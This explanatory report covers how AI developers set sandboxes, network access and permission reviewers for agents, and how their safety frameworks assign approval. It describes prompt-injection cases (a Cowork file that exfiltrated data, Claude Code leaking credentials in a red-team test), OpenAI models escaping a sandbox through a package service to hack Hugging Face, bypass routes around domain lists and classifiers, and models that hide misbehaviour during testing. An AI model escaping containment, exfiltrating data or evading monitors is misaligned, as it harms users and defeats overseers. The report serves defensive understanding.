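# How AI developers decide which tools and network access to grant their models

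## What does it mean to give a model tools and network access?

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI let their models run programs, edit files, search the web and operate other companies' software. They have to decide which of these things a model may do, on which machines, and with what network access. They make these decisions when they train the model, test it, give it to employees or outside testers, and sell it to the public. A model with a command line and an internet connection can delete data, leak secrets or attack other computers without a person carrying out the action, whereas a model that can only write text can do harm mainly through the people who read it.

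### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model receives text and returns text. To let it act, a developer connects it to a harness, which is software that gives the model instructions and a list of tools, and carries out the actions the model requests. Each request is a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its input, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the model's input and calls the model again. A model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and seeing their results is called an agent. Anthropic (2026) uses much the same definition in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but acknowledges that the field has not settled on one.

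The effects of an agent's commands depend on where they run. Developers often run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the commands can read, change or reach. Outbound access is permission for the sandbox to open connections to other systems, including those on the internet. Those systems use credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, to check that a request comes from someone entitled to make it.

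Anthropic's comments describe four layers: the model, its tools, the harness and the execution environment. The company argues that the harness and the environment affect the severity of a failure more than the model does. A model that follows a malicious instruction may do very little harm in a tight sandbox, but the same failure can leak passwords if the model has access to them.

### One request, followed through the layers

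Suppose a programmer types "install this software package and run the tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on her own computer. A package is ready-made code that other software builds on, and it comes from a registry, a public collection such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.

The harness passes her request to the model, which returns a tool call containing an install command. The command does not run until the harness has checked whether it is allowed. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes the order of these checks. In "auto mode", the built-in default in current versions, the harness first checks rules written by the programmer or her employer, and a matching rule to allow, ask or deny usually settles the decision. Reading files and editing inside the project folder mostly go ahead without review. Almost everything else, including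 the install command, goes to a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks it. Anthropic's default rules let the classifier approve packages that the project's own files already declare. They block an install that bypasses a company's internal registry for a public one, provided someone has told the classifier that the internal registry exists. If the programmer has chosen manual mode, she sees the command and decides herself whether to run it.

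The next control is the sandbox, which is off by default in Claude Code on a personal computer, according to Anthropic's documentation. Without it, the command can reach whatever the programmer's own commands can. With the sandbox on, the operating system lets the command write only to the project folder and a few other places, and the command has no direct access to the network. A proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. That list starts empty, so the registry needs separate approval. In manual mode, the programmer gives it. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts it needs alongside the command, the classifier judges the hosts and command together, and an approval opens those hosts for that command only. An employer's administrator can also lock the list, in which case the proxy blocks any unlisted host without requesting approval.

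Installing a private package also requires a credential, in this case a token for the registry. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer's files, including credential files, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of files to protect. The programmer can "mask" the token so that the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved hosts.

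Then the command runs. Installing a package can execute code written by the package's author, and running the tests executes more. The classifier assessed the command's text before it ran, but the operating system's limits apply to whatever the command does. The output then goes back to the model, and an attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a package's description or an error message. The model may follow them as if they came from the user, an attack called prompt injection.

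Other products differ in who or what decides whether to allow the same request. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* covers Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's servers, which can reach registries from the start. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex, a coding agent whose network access is off by default. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* describes a recommended list of destinations for its Copilot agent.

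| Where the agent runs | Network at the start | What happens to the install |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, own computer, sandbox off (default) | The computer's own connection | Classifier reviews the command, or the user in manual mode |
| Claude Code, own computer, sandbox on | No allowed domains | Classifier or user must also approve the registry |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's servers | Registries and other listed domains | The registry is reachable; with access set to "None" the install fails |
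| Codex, own computer | Off | User must approve, or an automated reviewer if the user has turned one on |
| Codex, OpenAI's servers | On during setup, then off | Packages specified in advance install before the agent starts |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Recommended list, on by default | Common operating-system package repositories are reachable |

During setup on OpenAI's servers, the machine has internet access and any secrets the customer has configured, but no agent is choosing actions, since that combination would be dangerous. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the customer enables internet access. This is less convenient, because an offline agent cannot download another package if it turns out to need one partway through a task.

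### How a package service becomes an internet connection

A sandbox without internet access may still need software packages, so developers commonly let it reach one internal package service and nothing else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company did this in training and testing. The service itself had internet access so that it could download packages.

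An agent has indirect access to a network when it can reach that network through a permitted service that is connected to it. For example, when a package service does not hold a package that an agent requests, it fetches the package from a public registry and passes it back. The sandbox itself never connects to the internet, but the agent's request has reached an outside machine and a file written by strangers has come back. If the agent can also get the service to contact other addresses, it can use the service's connection as its own. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped through a package service in this way and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

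A model restricted to a list of approved websites can still leak data through one of them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a flaw, reported by an outsider, in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's own API, because the product cannot function without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The model followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy enforcing the list let the files through because their destination was approved. Anthropic now thinks of an allowed domain as a "capability grant", meaning that allowing a domain allows every function it offers. It fixed the flaw by adding another proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

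A longer list of permitted domains gives data more possible ways out. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list for Codex customers called "Common dependencies". The list had 71 package-management domains when the programmer Simon Willison examined it in June 2025, and he warned that any of them might provide a way to get data out. He endorsed OpenAI's advice to restrict the types of web request as well, so that an agent can fetch pages but not post data. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an agent can still include data in the web address it requests.

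Some tools bypass the sandbox's network rules. Claude Code's page-fetching tool runs outside the command sandbox, so the sandbox's domain list does not restrict it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, connectors to outside services work even when the customer has not listed their hosts, because the traffic passes through Anthropic's servers. GitHub's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command tool. Codex's web search is more limited. By default, it uses an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent reads stored results rather than live pages. A setting labelled "no network access" therefore describes only one route, and a reader has to check what the other tools can reach.

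### Rules and reviewers

Least privilege, an old principle in security engineering, means giving a program only the access its task requires. For agents, it applies to what they can do within each tool as well as to which tools they get. Anthropic's comments give the example of an agent that needs to read some email but not all of it. They also illustrate the principle's limits with a hypothetical agent that has no email access but passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Each of its permissions was reasonable, but nobody intended them to allow this.

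A default-deny rule blocks everything that someone has not expressly allowed. The empty domain lists above work this way. The opposite approach blocks known dangers and allows the rest, so someone must foresee each danger.

Neither rule handles exceptions, and agents doing ordinary work need many. A permission prompt asks a person to approve or refuse an exception before the agent acts. This works as long as people read the prompts, but Anthropic has found that they pay less attention to each one as the number grows. An automated reviewer is a model or classifier that approves, blocks or escalates actions in a person's place. It avoids the problem of human fatigue, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a reviewer would replace prompts as the default on several customer plans, and reported that Anthropic's staff work under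 the same default.

Reviewers differ in which actions they check. Claude Code's classifier checks most commands, whether or not they run in a sandbox. Codex's reviewer checks only requests that already needed approval, such as a request to run a command outside the sandbox, so OpenAI relies on the sandbox to contain everything that runs inside it.

### Five settings

Who makes these choices, and what they are trying to achieve, depends on the setting.

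- **Training.** The developer's researchers and infrastructure engineers typically control the sandboxes in which a model practises tasks. Coding tasks need packages, and the model's behaviour is still changing.
- **Capability testing.** The developer's evaluation staff typically control this setting, and they want to know the most a model can do. For a test of hacking ability they run it with reduced safeguards, leaving out the blocking classifiers or instructions that public products carry, because a refusal would hide the ability they are trying to measure.
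- **Staff use.** Security teams and administrators set the limits for employees, who want agents to work on the company's real code and systems, often with models not yet released. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes controls that its employees cannot override: some domains are open, some are blocked, and an unfamiliar one requires approval.
- **Outside testers and selected partners.** The partner often runs the environment, on terms agreed with the developer, because it needs to test or use the model independently. The developer then depends on the partner's engineering. OpenAI has disclosed that Irregular, a testing firm, notified it on July 29, 2026 of an incident in which a misconfigured environment let models reach the public internet after they had been told they had no access.
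- **Public products.** The developer sets the defaults, and customers or their administrators adjust them, since one product has to serve people with very different machines and skills. A programmer can judge a shell command in a permission prompt. Many office workers cannot, which is why Anthropic runs Cowork's code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

### Weighing the risk

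Anthropic's account of how it contains its products splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Written as a formula:

expected harm = *p* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that a bad action happens and *D* is the damage that the granted access allows. In an invented example, if an agent does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and its access limits the damage to $1,000, the expected harm is ten cents a task. If the developer gives it a credential for a database whose loss would cost $1 million, the expected harm rises to $100 a task. To bring it back to ten cents, the developer must make the bad action a thousand times rarer or cut the damage to $1,000 again, perhaps by making the credential read-only.

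Better training, prompts and reviewers lower the probability of a harmful action (*p*), while sandboxes, narrower credentials and blocked destinations lower the damage it can do (*D*). Either can justify wider access, but they fail differently, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, which told the agent to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had no sign of an attack to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outbound connections would have stopped it.

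One weakness of the formula is that its factors are not independent. A more capable model makes fewer blunders, but it also finds more unexpected routes to a goal and can do more with the same access. A developer may also underestimate *D* because of indirect access. And *p* is hard to measure when bad actions are rare, while an average is a poor guide to a single catastrophic failure. Anthropic also weighs the benefit lost by withholding access, and argues that this loss grows as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. Even so, it judged the possible damage from Claude Mythos Preview too high for release in April 2026.

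### What the public can know

The public evidence on these decisions consists mainly of safety frameworks (developers' published policies on severe risks), risk and incident reports, product documentation, submissions to governments, and laws. Developers wrote most of it about themselves, and it is more reliable where outsiders can easily check it. Anthropic has published the code of its sandbox, and anyone can install Claude Code or Codex to test a documented default, but outsiders can't inspect a training run or an employee's permissions. Anthropic argued for its automated reviewer in a product announcement, though the argument draws partly on tests by outside firms.

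Independent accounts are available for a few events. After the Hugging Face incident, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report. The investigation concentrated on the models' behaviour during one week in July, so OpenAI itself remains the source for much of the information about earlier access decisions. A press article, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), pointed to matters that the company had still not disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published far more than other developers about how they grant access internally, but the others' limited disclosure is not evidence that their practices are stricter or looser.

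## Who must sign off under the published safety frameworks?

A developer's formal approval rules are mostly in its safety framework. Typically, staff measure what a model can do, reviewers assess the results and the planned safeguards, and senior executives decide whether to go ahead. OpenAI's rules, which describe this process in detail, apply mainly to whole models and releases. They leave most decisions about a particular tool or network connection to engineering and security staff.

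### OpenAI's capability thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and reaching either one triggers required safeguards.

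| Area | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process itself when connected to laboratory equipment |
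| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
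| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High in any of three risk areas needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

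Only the cybersecurity row requires safeguards for staff use at the High level. A model rated High for self-improvement alone would need security controls but not those safeguards, even though it would be especially useful to OpenAI's researchers, who would have good reason to give it wide access. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted after the second version came out, tentatively favours requiring safeguards against misalignment for such a model too.

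### From test results to a decision

Review begins when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and agents used only by its staff if they substantially advance what its systems can do. It also covers significant changes to an existing model's deployment conditions that make the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable.

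OpenAI staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or request deeper testing. If safeguards are needed, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could happen, lists the safeguards against each, gives evidence that the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk.

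The advisory group can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or the chief executive's designee ("OpenAI Leadership"), who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk for the company. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

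OpenAI can release a model without its advisory group's approval, so that approval is not a sign-off in the strict sense. OpenAI states that leadership may act without the group's participation, and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The group has more authority earlier in the process, when it approves the descriptions of how severe harm could occur and decides whether the framework covers an ambiguous case.

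The board has the strongest formal power but need not approve a release in advance. It can prevent harm from a risky decision only if it learns of the decision early enough to reverse it. Once a model has reached customers or an outside network, reversing the decision cannot undo harm already done. Employees have a weaker check. They can report suspected violations and request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information.

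*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Disbanding the team could affect the quality of the evidence even if the approvers stayed the same.

### Has OpenAI replaced the framework?

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, but public evidence suggests version 2 was still in force in November. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Towards safety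 cases for frontier AI training* said on September 28 that the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices. OpenAI's November ratings for its GPT-6.2 models used the same three areas and two levels as version 2.

In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. However, OpenAI's September 1 announcement, *Path to Astra*, rated a model Critical under the existing framework and discussed the required safeguards. This was not necessarily a breach, because version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to specify its Critical safeguards in the framework itself. But because of the delay in updating it, anyone trying to establish what a Critical model needs now has to piece the rules together from several company posts.

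Two other OpenAI documents add to the Preparedness Framework without replacing it. The first, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on May 28, the company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The newer document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the decision-making chain and gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes.

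OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving between stages. This adds a checkpoint before general staff use, whereas version 2 mostly covers deployments that might cross a capability threshold.

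| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | November 2026 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A deployment that may reach a threshold not already addressed | Deployment of a model covered by the laws; later changes in risk | Moving to the next stage |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Same group, with outside experts where appropriate | Company safety review |
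| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Same chain | No separate chain reported |
| Who can overrule | Board | Same chain; the Irish board has oversight for EU purposes | No separate power reported |
| Internal use | Significant new agents; large-scale use of models rated High for cybersecurity | In some cases, for risks from evading oversight | Yes, as a separate stage |
| Tools and network access | Limits listed as example safeguards | Outbound access restricted by default | No live internet in training; internet and company systems available in staff use |

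### Who approves a particular connection?

Some thresholds in the Preparedness Framework depend on what a model can do with tools. The Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, describes a "tool-augmented model". An appendix also lists limits on internet access, other tools, credentials and file access as possible safeguards against a misaligned model.

Those limits support one of five arguments that OpenAI may use to show that such a model is safe enough, which is that the model's environment gives it no means of causing severe harm. The others are that the model lacks the ability to act alone, has good values, follows instructions reliably, or works under effective oversight. One or more of the five can suffice if they address all the plausible known routes to harm, so OpenAI can approve a model with broad network access based on the other arguments. OpenAI cautions that its examples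 are not a definitive checklist.

If a model is still in training and no deployment is planned, an engineer's request to let its sandbox contact an internal package service doesn't clearly trigger a review by the advisory group. OpenAI can bring a model under the framework during development, but it does so when its forecasts suggest a possible severe risk, and those forecasts can be wrong. Constantin reported that OpenAI's newer monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July 2026 because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

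If the model is already deployed, whether a new internet connection needs another review depends on the earlier safety argument. If the Safeguards Report relied on the model having no internet connection, adding one would undermine the report, and the case should go back to the advisory group under the rule on significant changes. If the report relied on monitoring instead, the connection might not require a new review. OpenAI's examples of a significant change are allowing customers to train the model further, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and adding "significant new features". A new network connection could count as a significant new feature, but someone would have to recognise its importance and raise it.

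The framework's security appendix is more relevant to the engineer's request. For High models, it requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve changes to systems and infrastructure before making them, and says that more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. It does not name the approvers or require the Safety Advisory Group to be one of them. The Frontier Governance Framework similarly lists sandboxes with restricted outbound access among its defences against insider threats, but doesn't say who may grant an exception. For models covered by EU law, it also says that connecting a model more deeply to OpenAI's own systems can increase risk enough to require a new assessment. This could lead to a new assessment when a model gains access gradually, provided someone notices that the risk has materially increased.

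Capability tests are a harder problem because much of the dangerous work happens before the advisory group has results to review. OpenAI tells its evaluators to use a model's strongest settings, the best available harness and a version that almost never refuses. The model therefore runs with reduced safeguards and capable tools while its abilities are still uncertain. Review before release comes too late to contain these tests, so their safety depends on the sandbox and the people who configure it.

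OpenAI's later changes address part of this problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. Under the November arrangements that EconoTimes described, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having teams of its models try to escape. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, with access to the internet and company systems, OpenAI checks whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

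Most of OpenAI's published rules leave individual grants to engineers and security teams. Since November, however, the company has tied broad classes of network access to a model's stage, so a safety review can determine whether staff may use a model online at all. The public accounts still do not identify who approves a particular website, credential or internal service within a stage. Passing the review could also open many routes at once, and the reviewers would then need to consider how those routes work together.

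### Other developers' approval chains

Other large developers have published similar procedures but revise them often. The versions compared here date from 2025, and later ones may assign these roles differently.

| Framework | What triggers the decision | Who prepares or reviews the case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold | Staff, with internal and outside comments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
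| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Staff prepare a safety case | An appropriate corporate governance body |
| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | Assessment of the risk left after safeguards | Research or product teams and, as needed, reviewers from several fields | A leadership team |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Assessment of a model's high-risk capabilities | Staff, who add a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates |
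| Amazon, February 2025 | A model exceeds a critical capability threshold | The evaluation team | Senior leadership |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, differed from OpenAI's chain by requiring two people to make the decision. They were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive charged with carrying out the policy. If they decided to proceed, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust is a group of people without a financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. The policy did not require either body to approve each release, but the board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust.

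Anthropic reorganised the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026, and committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports must explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's safeguards fit together, and must assess the overall risk. Some also require outside review. Regular reports can examine risks that build up through staff use between releases, which an approval process tied to each new model could miss. Version 3.4 was in force by August 2026.

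Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Its September 2025 framework extended this review to some large-scale internal deployments, because a model able to speed up AI research could be dangerous before public release. The February 2025 version named the company's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council as one example of a body that might approve its response to a dangerous capability. Under Amazon's framework, the results went to the senior vice-president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The chief security officer could help when the safety argument depends on network restrictions, but would still need to know about any exceptions that engineers had made.

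xAI's August 2025 framework put more emphasis on numerical targets. One criterion for deployment was that the model should lie in fewer than half the cases in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The company planned to assign "risk owners" to deal with particular risks.

### When is a risk low enough?

The approvers also need a standard for deciding whether the evidence is good enough. At OpenAI, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this phrase does not specify how much assurance is required. Any acceptable safeguards would meet this standard by definition, so it does not help a reviewer tell them from inadequate ones.

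A simple invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a team asks a model to escape from a sandbox 1,000 times, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and represent real use, then the upper limit of the escape rate, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

At that upper limit, 100,000 similar runs would produce about 300 escapes. One reviewer might accept the result because the team saw no escapes, while another might reject it because a single escape could be disastrous. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't give a maximum acceptable escape rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell which reviewer has applied the framework correctly.

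The critic also argues that a model that intended to evade its safeguards might behave well in testing and take a harmful action only rarely after deployment. Even a large number of successful tests would then be weak evidence, because they would not represent real use. This matters for OpenAI's arguments based on good values and reliable instruction-following, which can draw on test results and the record of earlier models. Restrictions on network access do not depend on the model's intentions in the same way, although a capable model may still find a flaw in them.

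The critique also predicts that OpenAI will do what its leadership wants, and doubts that the advisory group or board would successfully object. The framework's text supports part of this concern, because leadership appoints the advisory group and can proceed without it. The prediction about the board is harder to assess, because the board has formal power to reverse decisions, but the text cannot show how directors would use that power under pressure.

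Outside checks could make the standard less dependent on OpenAI's judgement. According to the critique, OpenAI promised audits by qualified independent parties in the first version of the framework, then ignored that commitment. The second version provides for outside testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and suitable testers are available. The critic calls this weaker but more honest, and also praises the second version's clearer structure and greater attention to misalignment during internal use. Fortune (2025) found AI safety and security experts divided over the update, with some commending OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

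OpenAI's documents partly address the charge of vagueness. Version 2 acknowledges that many of the safeguard techniques need further research, which is a reason to avoid a fixed checklist that could soon become outdated. OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it allows for "appropriate safety margins" and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that judgement. These practices would make a decision easier to audit, but OpenAI does not publish the size of the margins.

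OpenAI goes further in its post on safety cases, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge in complex ways that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. That reasonably explains leaving some uncertainty in the final judgement, but it is a less persuasive reason for omitting limits that OpenAI can already measure.

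Some of OpenAI's newer operating rules set numerical limits. eWeek reported that the company halts a process if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether OpenAI had followed this rule. But a numerical standard can still be inadequate. xAI's target for lying is easy to check, but a model could meet it and still lie in nearly half the test cases.

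## What may a customer's agent do by default, and who can widen it?

A customer's agent gets its permissions from the settings of the product it runs in, while safety frameworks govern whether the developer releases the model. The developer chooses the default settings, and users and their employers' administrators can change them. OpenAI's Codex starts inside a sandbox with the network off, while Anthropic's Claude Code starts without a sandbox and relies on its classifier.

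### Where Anthropic's agents run

Anthropic tries to match each product's isolation to how well its typical user can supervise an agent. The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container, a lightweight isolated environment whose files last only for the session. The code cannot access the user's computer, so the user does not have to judge commands. The isolation also limits the agent, which has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's own files. For claude.ai, Anthropic's main security task is to isolate customers' sessions from each other and from its own infrastructure.

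Claude Code runs on the programmer's own machine with access to her files, command line and network connection, because a coding agent would be of limited use without them. An optional sandbox limits where commands can write and blocks unapproved network destinations, but Anthropic's documentation lists several gaps. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and some helper programs run outside it. It does not work on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to retry it outside, which requires approval from the user in manual mode or from a classifier in auto mode.

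Cowork has a stricter design because its limits can't depend on users who cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. From the user's computer, its virtual machine contains only the folder the user has chosen and a settings folder, so the user's passwords stay outside it. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, writable, or writable with deletion blocked.

The first version of Cowork put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no program outside could grant an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, the program that launches each command also decides whether to sandbox it, so a malicious instruction or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. Because Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Anthropic moved the loop that chooses actions outside it, while the code the loop produces still runs inside. Anthropic considers the loss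 of security minimal. The isolation also prevents employers' security software from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine. Their administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

Claude can also operate the user's real desktop, opening applications and clicking as a person would. It does this with no isolation, and the user approves each application separately. A related product, Claude in Chrome, controls a web browser. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent may visit an address the user has named, but the classifier blocks browser actions that could send page content or credentials to another site. An agent that controls a browser can get around limits that an employer has set elsewhere. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, points out in *Zero risk isn't the job* that a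 company might remove the "delete" function from an agent's database connection, but the agent could still delete the data through an engineer's browser.

### Codex's defaults

According to OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026, commands that Codex runs on a personal computer can by default write only to the current project and temporary folders, and they have no network access. If the project folder is not under version control, which records changes so that people can undo them, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. Even in a writable folder, Codex protects the version history and its own settings from changes. It asks the user for permission before going beyond these limits or taking any action in a connected application that the application has labelled destructive.

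If a user turns on network access for Codex's commands, they can connect to any destination unless she also enables a separate filter. With the filter on, the commands can reach only the destinations she lists, and the list starts empty.

Users can let an automated reviewer called Auto-review decide approval requests for them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change. OpenAI says a person is still the default reviewer.

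| Product | What its commands can change at the start | Who decides on anything further |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Files in a temporary container | The user has no commands to approve |
| Claude Code, sandbox off (default) | Whatever the user's account can change, once a command passes review | Classifier, or the user in manual mode |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | The project folder and a few other places | Classifier, or the user in manual mode |
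| Cowork | The attached folder | The user attaches folders, within any limits set by an administrator |
| Claude operating the screen | Applications on the real desktop | The user, one application at a time |
| Codex | The project folder, except its version history and settings | The user, or Auto-review if turned on |

### From prompts to a sandbox to a reviewer

When Claude Code launched, the model could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Within weeks, users showed approval fatigue, paying less attention as prompts piled up. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic published a later count of 97%.

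A high approval rate may reflect harmless commands rather than careless users. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they do object when they have something worth reading. Many also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

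OpenAI found similar habits in its internal traffic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals turned off.

Anthropic's first remedy was the sandbox, introduced in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which lets the agent work freely within limits that are set once. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%.

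At a 93% approval rate, a user who sees 100 prompts under the original system approves 93 and refuses 7. With the sandbox on, she sees only 16 of those prompts, and the other 84 actions go ahead without one. If her refusals were spread evenly, about six of the seven actions she would have refused would now run without a prompt, and the sandbox would have to contain the damage. In practice, her refusals would probably cluster among requests to leave the sandbox, which still produce prompts, so the real number should be lower. She also has far fewer decisions to make and may make each more carefully.

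The sandbox did not solve the problem, partly because it takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. The company wanted an option for people who would otherwise skip every check. It released auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it generally available on July 10.

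On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Customers using Claude through the Enterprise plan, the API or a cloud provider still had to choose it. By late November, Anthropic's documentation described it as the default on every plan and provider for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Scripts that run without a user still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extends automated review beyond programmers.

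### How auto mode decides

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. In the design Anthropic described, it does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the results of tool calls, since a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions. These exclusions leave the classifier with less information. For example, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

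The review has two stages. First the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and actions that pass go ahead. If it flags an action, it considers the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most harmless actions need only the quick check, and the second stage allows many of the rest. A separate detector scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspected prompt injection.

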